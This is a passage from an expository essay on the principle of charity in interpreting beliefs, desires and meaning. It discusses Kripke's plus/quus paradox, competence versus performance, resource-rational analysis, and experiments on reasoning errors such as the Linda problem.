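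The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock objects that this is circular. To work out what we would believe in Paul's position, we have to know his position, which includes his other beliefs and desires. Gibson replies that an interpreter can propose a whole set of attitudes at once, then check how well they fit with each other and with what was going on around Paul.

Davidson's view moved closer to Grandy's. He allowed for "intelligible error" and came to agree with Lewis that an interpreter should maximise intelligibility, not agreement. According to Gibson, the two probably still differed, because Davidson judged intelligibility by whether a person's beliefs were justified, whereas Grandy's principle seems to allow for ways of thinking that are common but not justified.

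### Four interpretations of a cold remedy

Suppose Ruth has a cold and drinks a bitter syrup that her grandmother used to make. The syrup does nothing for colds, but she has always recovered within a week of taking it.

An interpreter who maximises the truth of the beliefs he attributes will say that Ruth knows the syrup won't cure her. His rule doesn't cover desires, so he has to find one that explains why she drinks the syrup anyway. Perhaps she wants to keep up a family custom.

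If he maximises rationality instead, he will reason that Ruth knows colds go away by themselves and that she therefore gives the syrup only a slim chance of working. Drinking something so bitter then makes sense only if she is desperate to get well.

Ruth's neighbour might assume that she is like him. When he has a cold, he drinks hot lemon because he believes it soothes his throat and he wants comfort, so he ascribes the same belief and desire to her.

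Under the principle of humanity, her history matters most. Someone she trusted gave her the syrup, and she got better every time, so she is fairly sure it works. She wants to get well about as much as anyone does.

| What the interpreter maximises | What Ruth believes | What Ruth wants |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The syrup does nothing for colds | To keep up a family custom |
| Rationality | The syrup has a slim chance of working | To get well sooner, at almost any cost |
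| Similarity to the neighbour | The syrup soothes a sore throat | Comfort |
| Intelligibility, given her history | The syrup will probably work | To get well sooner, as most people do |

These rules are most useful as starting assumptions that evidence can outweigh. Suppose an interpreter first thinks Ruth is four times as likely to be keeping up a custom as to trust the syrup. A pharmacist then offers her an equally bitter medicine that does shorten colds, and she takes it instead of the syrup. If she is ten times as likely to do this when she wants to get well as when she wants to keep up a custom, the odds change from 4 to 1 for the custom to 10 to 4 against it.

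Her switch to the medicine doesn't show whether she is desperate or just trusts the syrup, because she wants to get well either way. As with the umbrella, we would need a choice in which her credence is the same on both interpretations. We could offer her a medicine that she is certain will work but that tastes ten times as bad. She will probably take it only if she is desperate.

### How strong the assumption should be

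Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five strengths of the principle, from weakest to strongest:

1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't give any special preference to the view that they are irrational.
3. Don't judge them irrational unless you have evidence for an account of what they are doing instead of reasoning well.
4. Judge them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
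5. Never judge them irrational.

An interpreter who follows the fifth rule gives irrationality a probability of zero from the start, so no evidence could change his mind. Thagard and Nisbett recommend the third rule. The account of Ruth's mistake would then be that she credits the syrup with recoveries that would have happened anyway. The third rule is close to Grandy's principle, because both allow an interpreter to ascribe a mistake once he can explain it.

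Their main argument against the two strongest rules is that evidence about a language accumulates. Once translators have seen how people use "and" and "not" in many ordinary sentences, one contradictory remark gives them more reason to accept that the speaker contradicted himself than to revise the translation. Every sentence follows logically from a contradiction, as Quine pointed out, but people don't draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. Someone may hold contradictory beliefs about one subject while reasoning well about others.

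Some of Thagard and Nisbett's examples are better than others. The Nuer, a people of South Sudan, are reported to say that swamp light is spirit but to deny that spirit is swamp light. These claims are contradictory only if "is" means "is identical to". Someone could likewise say that ice is water but deny that water is ice, because not all water is ice. In central Morocco, Berber communities believe that God selects certain holy men, although in practice the men's neighbours select them. Perhaps these communities think that God acts through the neighbours. Thagard and Nisbett dismiss the general complaint that anthropologists may have misunderstood people, calling it unanswerable and question-begging. But an anthropologist could investigate a specific suggestion like this one by asking the people concerned.

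Their example from Hegel is more convincing. He wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment, intending to challenge the principle that contradictions cannot be true. A translator who charitably removed the contradiction would get him wrong.

Thagard and Nisbett think the case for charity is better for choices than for reasoning, because some belief or desire we haven't noticed could justify almost any choice. When people bet badly in experiments, for example, critics often suggest that the subjects wanted amusement or self-esteem more than money. That may be true, but we need independent evidence for it. Similarly, before deciding that Ruth drinks the syrup out of loyalty to a family custom, we should find out whether she keeps up any others.

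### People unlike the interpreter

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that we normally compare other people with ourselves, not with a perfect reasoner. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little change, he assumes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

He also imagines two employees who fail to prevent a disaster. Oscar is a safety engineer whose data implied that there would be an explosion, but only through a theorem that nobody proved until six months later. Otto had memorised an instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashed. He saw the light and did nothing, and he says evacuating never occurred to him. Both men failed to draw a conclusion from what they knew. We readily accept Oscar's explanation because we would have missed the danger too, but we suspect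 Otto of hiding something because we can't imagine making his mistake.

On Stich's account, to say that Ruth believes the syrup works is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead *us* to say "The syrup works." The less someone's reasoning resembles ours, the harder it becomes to say what they believe. He calls this "Protagorean parochialism", after Protagoras, who said that man is the measure of all things. As a result, whether a claim about a stranger's beliefs is true depends partly on who makes it. In 1983 Stich concluded that beliefs described in this way had no place in a scientific psychology, though by 1996 he thought the question was still open.

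An interpreter who judges people against standards of good reasoning, instead of against herself, may still be parochial. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Collected Papers, Volume 2* reports that research by Nisbett and others persuaded Stich that people in different cultures reason differently. Stich argued that their standards for judging reasoning could differ too, in which case the interpreter's standards might be as parochial as her opinions. Other philosophers, including Alvin Goldman and Fred Dretske, have criticised his relativism.

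Even so, interpreters can learn to understand mistakes that once seemed incredible. Otto's story becomes easier to believe once we know some people freeze in emergencies, and Ruth's trust in the syrup makes more sense once we hear about her grandmother. Grandy's principle requires only that people's attitudes be *connected* as ours are, so an interpreter can use it to ascribe opinions she finds absurd. It would help much less with a creature whose beliefs and desires were connected in ways no human being's are.

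The American philosopher Stanley Cavell gave a reason to think that some similarity between interpreter and speaker is unavoidable. In *Must We Mean What We Say?* (1969), he asked how people who have learned a word from a few examples go on to apply it to new cases in ways that others accept. He answered that they share a sense of what resembles what, what is funny and what is outrageous. He thought that communication rests on shared responses like these rather than on impersonal rules.

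If Cavell is right, an interpreter who assumes that a speaker shares her basic responses is not just being narrow-minded, because without shared responses they could not understand each other. Davidson similarly called "charity" a misnomer, since the principle had nothing to do with kindness. But this supports assuming only limited similarity, since Ruth and her neighbour can find the same things funny or outrageous and still disagree completely about medicine.

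### Choosing between the rules

Better prediction is one reason to prefer a rule. The principle of humanity did better than maximising truth in Paul's case, and an interpreter could count how often each rule's first guesses predict what people do. But he would always be testing a belief and a desire together. If two rules lead to interpretations that predict the same choices in every situation, as the ordinary and bubble interpretations of Karl do, the rules will have identical records. New evidence will then leave the odds between the two interpretations unchanged, so the interpreter's conclusion will depend entirely on his starting assumption.

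He could also ask whether the person accepts the interpretation. When Paul finds out that the man beside him is called Ron, he will probably say, "Oh, I thought his name was John," which supports Grandy's interpretation. Ruth's answer may be harder to use, because she might tell her doctor that the syrup is only a family custom, to avoid a lecture, and tell her grandmother that it works wonders. To know which answer to believe, the interpreter has to consider what she wants from each listener. Lee (2006) points out that traditional accounts of charity rely on rules of logic, probability and evidence, and overlook the social norms between the interpreter and the person being interpreted.

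Some people favour a strong principle of charity out of respect, since it can seem arrogant to call others irrational, especially people from another culture. Thagard and Nisbett reply that people's right to an equal say in politics doesn't depend on their reasoning equally well. If we refuse to recognise mistakes in reasoning, we can't help anyone correct them. And if we assume everyone reasons perfectly, we are likely to blame bad motives for harm someone caused by mistake.

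If Ruth sincerely says that the syrup works, an interpreter who maximises truth has to explain away what she says. His rule may still seem respectful, because it credits her with knowing as much about colds as her doctor does. The principle of humanity lets him take her at her word and still think she is wrong. But if she is just keeping up a custom, he would misinterpret her by crediting her with an understandable mistake, and doing so would be no more respectful.

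## Whether a mistake can be told from an intention

An interpreter who says that Ruth is wrong about her syrup has to assume that she drinks it to cure her cold. If she drinks it just to keep up a custom, she has made no mistake. Similarly, a wrong answer to a sum is a mistake only if the person was trying to add. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "+", and set out an argument that nothing does. He found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he presented it without endorsing it.

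### Plus and quus

Suppose Ruth has only ever added numbers below 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but he suggests that she has always used "+" for a different operation, called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Everything Ruth has done with "+" fits quus as well as it fits plus. If she meant quus, she must answer 5 to keep using the sign as she did before.

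The sceptic admits that his suggestion is wild. But if it is false, he says, some fact about Ruth must make it false, and he asks her to name one. Quine would have let her cite only her behaviour, but Kripke's sceptic also lets her cite anything in her mind and assumes that her memory is perfect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that he asks about the past only because the two of them need a shared language to argue in. If no fact made it true that she meant plus yesterday, the same goes for what she means today.

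Her past sums don't help, because there are only finitely many of them and they fit both operations. She might reply that she learned a general method. To add 68 and 57, she counts out 68 marbles and then 57 more, pushes the heaps together and counts them all. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 if either of the original heaps had 57 marbles or more. The sceptic can ask the same question about any rule she cites to explain "count".

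A mental image doesn't help either. Wittgenstein imagined someone who pictures a cube whenever he hears the word "cube". With an unusual way of projecting it, the picture would also fit a triangular prism, so it doesn't by itself settle which objects the word applies to. A special feeling helps even less. If Ruth felt a certain tingle whenever she added, she couldn't work out from the tingle what 68 + 57 is.

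### What she would have answered

A better reply is that Ruth would have said 125 if anyone had asked her yesterday. She was disposed to give the sum, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On this view, she means by "+" whatever operation matches the answers she is disposed to give.

The sceptic can adjust his example to deal with this. Ruth would die before she finished reading some very long numbers, so she has no disposition to add them. He redefines quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Ruth could say that she would still give the sum if she had a much bigger brain and lived long enough, but nobody knows what such a person would do. Kripke thought she might go mad. If Ruth also says that she would be carrying out her intention to *add*, she has assumed what she was supposed to show.

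The British philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that could never arise. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports the American philosopher Paul Boghossian's answer that the glass on Alpha Centauri would be the same sort of glass, but a Ruth with a brain the size of the universe would be a very different sort of creature. That creature could probably beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't give the real Ruth the potential to be world champion.

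A more ordinary difficulty is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he says 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say he is wrong. But if "+" means whatever matches the answers he is disposed to give, he means an operation for which 28 is the right answer. To conclude from his dispositions that he means addition, we would first have to exclude his errors, but they are errors only if he means addition.

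Kripke's main objection was that we can predict from a disposition what Ruth *will* say, whereas what she means by "+" determines what she *should* say. Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning involves any real "should". The problem about Smith arises either way, because it requires only that an answer can be right or wrong.

### Competence and performance

Linguists have a similar problem when they record someone talking. People hesitate, lose track of their sentences and change their minds halfway through, so a recording doesn't directly show the rules of their language. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do with it. Performance also depends on memory, attention and slips, which Chomsky thought linguists should set aside to find the underlying rules.

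"The cake that the boy ate was stale" is easy to understand. Adding "who the dog bit" after "boy" gives "The cake that the boy who the dog bit ate was stale", which most people have to read twice. We could explain the difficulty by a rule of English against such sentences or, as Chomsky would, by the limits of memory. He would say that the sentence is grammatical but hard to follow because a listener has to remember both the cake and the boy while waiting to hear what happened to them. "The dog bit the boy who ate the cake that was stale" is much easier because it doesn't make the listener wait. Chomsky had shown that a listener with a limited memory could in principle follow a sentence of this easier kind at any length, but would fail if enough clauses were nested inside each other.

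This explanation is convincing because there is evidence for the memory limit independent of these sentences. Psychologists can measure memory with lists of digits, and people can work out who bit whom if they have a pencil. Another of Chomsky's explanations has less support. He thought that nesting a clause inside another of the same kind was harder than other nesting, which limited memory wouldn't explain. So he suggested that listeners find it hard to start a mental procedure while already carrying it out. That is plausible, but his reason for proposing this limit was the difficulty it was meant to explain.

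The distinction can help with Smith. If he carries correctly on paper and forgets only when he adds in his head, his competence is in addition and the errors come from his memory. But if he never carries, even on paper with plenty of time, we can't tell from his answers whether he is adding badly or correctly following a different rule. A child who says "sleeped" raises the same question, because she breaks a rule of adult English while following one of her own.

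Kripke noticed that his argument threatened Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, since competence consists in knowing rules. Chomsky replied in *Knowledge of Language* (1986) that a linguist who ascribes a rule to a speaker is describing a state of the speaker's mind, and that nothing follows about what the speaker ought to say. Scholz, in *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply*, argues that this answer is inadequate and reveals an incoherence in Chomsky's approach. Chomsky's reply avoids Kripke's objection about "should", but a sceptic can still ask what makes the state knowledge of this rule rather than of a quus-like one.

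### Is impatience a mistake?

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later used the distinction between competence and performance to defend human reasoning. It could also separate what people value from the biases that keep them from acting on it. Their values would correspond to competence, and we would find them by setting aside temptation, forgetfulness and confusion, as a linguist sets aside slips of the tongue.

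Suppose Ruth would rather have £100 today than £110 next week. But if the £100 were a year away, she would wait an extra week for the £110. We can describe both choices with three invented numbers. Each pound is worth 1 to her, waiting an extra week subtracts 2, and getting the money today adds 15. Today's £100 is then worth 115 and next week's £110 is worth 108, so she takes the £100. When both payments are a year away, neither gets the extra 15, so she prefers the £110, by 108 to 100.

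On the "tempted" interpretation, the 15 measures a pull that makes Ruth act against her values. On the "eager" interpretation, it measures how much she values having money now. Both interpretations use the same numbers and predict the same choices, and they differ only in whether the 15 counts as part of what she wants.

To justify calling it a bias, we would need evidence like the evidence about memory, showing what produces the 15 and why it counts as a limit. Perhaps Ruth finds it hard to imagine next week. An experimenter could show her a photograph of the coat she plans to buy with the £110. If the 15 then fell to 3, she might have wanted the larger sum all along and needed help picturing what it would buy. Or the photograph might have created a new desire, as advertisers' photographs are meant to do. The experimenter can't tell which happened unless he already knows what Ruth values.

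He could also put her under pressure by making her choose while she remembers a long number. If she becomes more impatient, that suggests waiting takes mental effort, but it doesn't show which choice reflects her values. We often think people show what they really care about when they have no time to think, as when someone runs back into a burning house for a dog.

Pointing the problem out can help us tell a mistake from an intention. If Smith counts out 19 apples and then another 19, he will find that he has 38 and probably say, "Oh, I forgot to carry." He is correcting himself by a standard he already accepts, since he uses sums to find out how many things there are. Ruth might also say, "How silly, I'd only have had to wait a week." Or she might agree that her two choices follow an odd pattern, but say that she likes having money in her hand. If she still says so after thinking it over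 calmly with all the relevant information, we can call her impatience a bias only by a standard she rejects.

When people give something up as soon as they understand it, it was probably a mistake, and when they keep it, it is probably one of their values. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can go wrong in both directions. A gambler may still insist that his number is due after hearing every argument against it, and a shy person may give up a good preference because someone made it sound foolish. What people say on reflection is one more disposition, and it depends on who is asking, which arguments they hear first and how long they think. To decide which reflections to trust, we again need to know which contain mistakes.

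### Answering the sceptic

Some philosophers still think that dispositions can settle what people mean if we choose the right conditions. In 2020 Jared Warren proposed that someone means addition if she nearly always gives the sum in normal situations, and if her other answers make up a shrinking share of the total as she answers more questions. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with her thinking. Warren can state these conditions without mentioning what she means.

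The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clearheaded person who meant quus might still say 125 by mistake. To rule this out, Warren would have to add that people mean addition in normal situations. He could reply that, on his theory, someone who keeps giving the sum with a clear head does mean addition. The objection assumes that a person's meaning could differ from all her clearheaded answers. Warren's theory has a more awkward result for Smith. If Smith fails to carry even when he is sober and rested, he doesn't mean addition, and his answer of 28 isn't wrong by his own rule.

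For values, it is hard to say which conditions are normal. On a theory like Warren's, Ruth's impatience would be one of her values if she still took the £100 when sober and well rested. But suppose she is hungry and wants cake. Hunger makes it harder to think clearly, but it also makes food worth more to her. Someone has to decide whether a hungry person's choices count, and that decision will affect what we say she values.

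Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about Ruth by herself makes it true that she means addition. On his account, we may still say that she does if her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes aren't bizarre. Saying 126 would be an understandable slip, but saying 5 would not. The practice is useful because it helps us identify, for example, which grocers we can trust to sell us five apples.

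Critics reply that this account relies on rules about when we may say that someone means addition, and the sceptic can ask what makes those rules mean one thing rather than another. A community has also done only finitely many sums, so its past use fits some version of quus. Wright (1984) agrees that a community's practice can support a thinner idea of correct use, but he thinks it can't provide the fully objective meaning that the lone speaker lacked. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* proposes giving up standards of correctness and explaining meaning as agreement between people's dispositions or, for someone alone, as the stability of her own.

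Agreement with other people is a much better test of arithmetic than of values. Ruth has a good reason to check her sum if everyone else says 125. But if everyone else would wait a week for an extra £10 and she wouldn't, she learns only that she is unusual. If most people were as impatient as Ruth, the same test would count her patient neighbour as biased instead.

Lewis answered that plus is a more natural thing to intend than quus. Boghossian doubts that naturalness, which applies to properties, also applies to mathematical functions. Other critics object that we just know what we mean, without comparing how natural various operations are. Lewis could reply that naturalness might help to make it true that Ruth means plus, even if she doesn't use it to find out what she means. But we can't use naturalness to tell whether Ruth is tempted or eager, because "sooner is better" seems no less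 natural than "a week makes little difference".

It may also be a basic fact that Ruth means addition, one that nothing simpler explains. Kripke admitted that this view might be impossible to refute, but he called it "desperate". He found it mysterious how a state of her finite mind could settle the right answer to infinitely many sums, and how she could know she was in it. Colin McGinn objected that Kripke had assumed without argument that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of some other kind. The objection is fair, since few people would stop believing they can add just because nobody can say what that ability consists in.

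Wright later offered an account of how we know such facts about ourselves. He held that what someone intends depends on her own best judgement about it, and he thought meaning was similar. If values also worked this way, Ruth would be eager if her most careful judgement was that she cared about having money now. This is attractive because it treats her as the authority on her own values. But her best judgement may differ between payday and the end of the month, and we would then need some way to choose between the two judgements.

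### Allowing for the cost of thinking

Psychologists have to explain people's errors even though philosophers still disagree about rules. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start from the fact that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. They narrow the choice by assuming that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. This is a modern version of the competence approach, except that it builds into the explanation the limits that Chomsky set aside.

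A researcher first describes the problem that someone's mind has to solve. She then makes assumptions about which mental steps the person can take, what each of them costs and how much a better answer would be worth. Next she works out which strategy has the highest score:

score = expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

Finally, she compares the strategy's predictions with what people do, and revises her assumptions if they don't match. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have equipped people with simple strategies that usually score well, and that people don't do this calculation themselves.

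Suppose a shop has seven umbrellas, and Ruth buys the first one she looks at, which is worth 6 to her. If she had looked at them all, she could have expected to find one worth 8. But if she loses 0.5 for each of the other six she examines, the full search scores only 8 − 3 = 5. Buying the first umbrella was then the better strategy, even though it seems careless. Researchers have explained several other apparent failings in this way. For example, people who think mainly about the best and worst things that could happen may be directing their limited attention to the outcomes that matter most.

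But her choice also fits different numbers. Perhaps examining each umbrella lowers her score by only 0.2, and she cares less about quality, so the best one would be worth only 7 to her. The full search then scores 7 − 1.2 = 5.8, and she should still buy the first one. To separate her values from her limits, the researcher would have to measure this reduction another way, such as by timing how long Ruth takes over each umbrella and finding out what else she could have done in that time.

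Resource-rational models can make wrong predictions. In some experiments, people earned points for correctly judging which way most of a group of moving dots were going. They took longer to decide than the strategy that would have earned points fastest, so they weren't making the best use of their time if points were all they wanted. A researcher could keep the model by assuming that they also disliked being wrong, but she would need independent evidence for this, as Thagard and Nisbett said about people who bet badly.

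Colombo (2020) accepts resource-rational analysis as a method for studying the mind but finds it unconvincing as a standard of how people ought to think. Lieder and Griffiths themselves describe it as a method, not a new standard. If it is only a method, a successful model shows that Ruth's impatience *could* be a good way to pursue certain goals with a limited mind, but not that she has those goals.

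Some researchers nevertheless want to use the approach to work out what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests it for AI systems that infer human values from behaviour. Such a system might treat a habit as a way to avoid the effort of planning, rather than assuming that the person loves whatever she does every day. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people who reason well but have limited memories. This is promising because we can test for a bad memory separately. If Ruth keeps buying milk she already has at home, we can give her a shopping list. If she stops, she had forgotten about the milk, and if she carries on, she may like having plenty.

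Effort and impatience are harder to treat as limits. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that resource-rational models represent the cost of thinking in the person's utility function, along with everything she wants. If Ruth buys the first umbrella because comparing umbrellas bores her, the model subtracts her boredom from her utility. But she could reasonably say that she values not being bored.

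## What experiments on reasoning errors show about charity

Psychologists have found simple problems that most people get wrong, including people who have studied statistics. If these mistakes are genuine, an interpreter who assumes that people always reason well will often misunderstand them. But an answer is a mistake only if the person understood the question as the experimenter did, and we have to interpret the person to decide whether they did.

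### Four cards and a beer

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show E, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter asks which cards you must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or just E, but the rule allows any letter on the back of the 4. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird reported early experiments in which only five of 128 people chose E and 7.

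People do much better with a version about drinking. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked 40 students in Florida to imagine they were police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The four cards, each standing for one customer, showed "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16". Twenty-nine students correctly chose "beer" and "16", though none of them solved a version with letters and numbers.

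The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby thought that natural selection had given people a special ability to detect cheats. But the two tasks also differ in that the police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it, whereas Wason's subjects had to test whether the rule was true. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that choosing E and 4 is a sensible way to test a general rule about rare things. To find out whether a mushroom makes people ill, you would talk to people who had eaten it and people who were ill, not to the millions who feel fine. This explains why someone might choose the 4, but the choice is still wrong, because Wason's rule was only about the four cards on the table.

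### A positive test

In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues gave a medical problem to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If someone tests positive and you know nothing about their symptoms, what is the chance that they have the disease?

If 1,000 people take the test and it never misses a case, the one person who has the disease tests positive, along with about 50 healthy people. So only about one in 51 people with a positive result is ill, or roughly 2 per cent. Samuels, Stich and Bishop report in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that 18 per cent of the Harvard group gave an answer close to this, while 45 per cent said 95 per cent.

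In 1996 Cosmides and Tooby published a version that used counts instead of percentages. They told participants that 50 out of 1,000 healthy people test positive, and asked how many people who test positive have the disease. This time 76 per cent got it right. Cosmides and Tooby argued that our ancestors learned about risks by seeing events one at a time, so human minds deal better with "3 out of 20" than with "15 per cent". The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer held the same view, and wrote that such errors "disappear" when people get the information in the right form.

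However, the version with counts also made the question clearer. A false positive rate of 5 per cent means that 5 per cent of *healthy people* test positive. Someone who thought it meant that 5 per cent of *positive results* are wrong would reason correctly and still answer 95 per cent. The new version rules out this misunderstanding and also states that the test never misses a case. So we can't tell how many of the Harvard group ignored the rarity of the disease and how many misunderstood a technical term. Either mistake could lead a doctor to alarm a healthy patient, but only the first is an error in reasoning.

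### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first.

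Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging probability by resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a typical one. When they left out the description and called her just a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody ranked the probabilities correctly.

A charitable interpreter might say that the students were answering a different question. Perhaps they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Or perhaps they took "probable" to mean something like "believable" or "in character", in which case their answer was correct. Tversky and Kahneman agreed that if a friend asks what Linda is up to these days, it could be reasonable to mention feminism, because the answer is more informative and only slightly less likely to be true. They tried several variations to find out whether such readings explained the result.

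| What the students did | Number of students | Preferred "bank teller and feminist" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rated how probable each statement was, from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rated them after "bank teller" became "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Chose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Chose between an argument from resemblance and the correct argument | 58 | 65% |

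The ratings and the "whether or not" version test whether students took "bank teller" to exclude feminists. Some may have, since fewer made the error when the wording ruled out that reading, but 57 per cent still did.

The bet tests what the students meant by "probable", because someone who wants to win $10 has no reason to care which statement is more in character. The error rate fell from 85 to 56 per cent, which might mean that about a third of the original errors were misunderstandings of the word. Tversky and Kahneman suggested instead that betting helped some students notice that one bet wins whenever the other does. Either way, more than half the students chose a bet that could win only if the other did too.

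Another experiment avoided both "probable" and "and". Students imagined rolling a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. They could win $25 if the sequence they chose turned up somewhere in the results. Two of the sequences, with R for red and G for green, were:

- RGRRR
- GRGRRR

The longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra G at the start, so it can't turn up unless the shorter one does. But it has a higher proportion of greens, which makes it look more like the results of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence. Tversky and Kahneman then showed another 88 students an argument for each choice, and 76 per cent accepted the correct one. This is good evidence of a real mistake, because it is hard to think of another question that the longer sequence would sensibly answer, and most people can see the error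 when someone points it out.

They also checked directly how people understood the wording of a similar question. In 1980, 93 people considered what might happen if the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final, and 72 per cent thought he was more likely to lose the first set *but win the match* than to lose the first set. Another 56 people marked which lists of sets won and lost fitted each description, and nearly all of them understood the descriptions in the ordinary way. The two groups were different, but it would be strange if only the first had misunderstood such simple English.

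Tversky and Kahneman recommended "interpretive charity", but they warned against excusing a mistake with an interpretation that the person would reject. They called an answer a fallacy only if most people who gave it would admit, after an explanation, that they had made a real error and should have known better. Doctors who had made the same kind of mistake about patients' symptoms were surprised and dismayed to learn of it. But one person who got the Linda problem wrong said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." This person may have understood the question but thought that logic had little to do with it, or may have taken "probable" in a looser sense. Some people who give the same answer may therefore be making a mistake, while others have misunderstood the question.

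### Kahneman and Hertwig work together

People also made fewer errors on questions like the one about Linda when they were asked for counts. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent made this error.

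Gigerenzer and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that counts help because they make clear that "probable" is meant mathematically. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that the error returns if separate groups estimate the two numbers. Hertwig then suggested that the word "and" caused the error. "We invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who aren't colleagues, so "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean everyone in either group. When he tried the experiment in Munich, 30 per cent of the students who saw this phrase asked which meaning he intended.

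Kahneman and Hertwig tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they asked students how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and each group of students saw only one of the phrases being compared. Hertwig predicted that "bank tellers *and are* feminists" would eliminate the conjunction error, because the phrase can't be read as covering everyone who belongs to either group, while Kahneman predicted that the error would remain.

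Their three experiments differed in which other questions the students answered about Linda. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues publicly registered their plans and then repeated the study online with 1,032 people (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). The table shows the average estimates.

| | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
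|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, with one other category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2001, with no other categories | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, with five other categories to rank | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, with no other categories | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

In 2001 Hertwig's prediction held only when students had no other categories to compare with Linda's job. Kahneman, who hadn't expected this, suggested that people read a phrase more carefully when it appears alone. The replication also used no other categories, but "and are" produced as large an error as "and". The result that favoured Hertwig therefore did not replicate, and Kahneman no longer needs a special explanation for it.

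The replication didn't entirely support Kahneman either. Both studies also described James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and asked about artists and Republicans. In 2001 the error appeared for James in some experiments but not others, and Chandrashekar and colleagues didn't find it for him at all. They suggest that James seemed less typical of an artist than Linda did of a feminist. This explanation fits Kahneman's account, but they thought of it after seeing the results.

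Because each person saw only one phrase, these studies can't show that any particular person made an error. If you say that 20 women in 100 like Linda are feminist bank tellers, you haven't contradicted yourself just because a stranger says that only 10 are bank tellers. Hertwig pointed out that comparing separate groups can produce absurd results. When the psychologist Michael Birnbaum had separate groups rate the size of 9 and 221, 9 was rated as larger, because the people who rated it were comparing it with other small numbers. An interpreter needs both answers from the same person to know that she is being inconsistent, as in the original version of the Linda problem.

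### Could everybody be reasoning badly?

In 1981 L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show people to be irrational. He started from Nelson Goodman's account of how we decide what counts as good reasoning. According to Goodman, we begin with particular inferences that seem right and look for rules that fit them. We change a rule if it leads to a conclusion we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we don't want to give up. When the rules and inferences agree, they are in "reflective equilibrium".

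Cohen thought that the standards of good reasoning come from the same intuitions psychologists use to discover people's underlying competence, much as linguists work out a grammar from what speakers find acceptable. On his view, the standards and the competence therefore can't conflict. Any apparent mistake must come from something else, such as inattention or a lack of mathematical training, or else the experimenter has applied the wrong standard.

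Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already described a problem for this view. Many people think that a number which hasn't come up for a long time is due, and some of them would still accept this as a rule after thinking it over. An American logic textbook of 1874 taught that if one face of a die hasn't appeared in very many throws, its chance of coming up approaches certainty. The rule presumably matched the writer's intuitions, but it is false.

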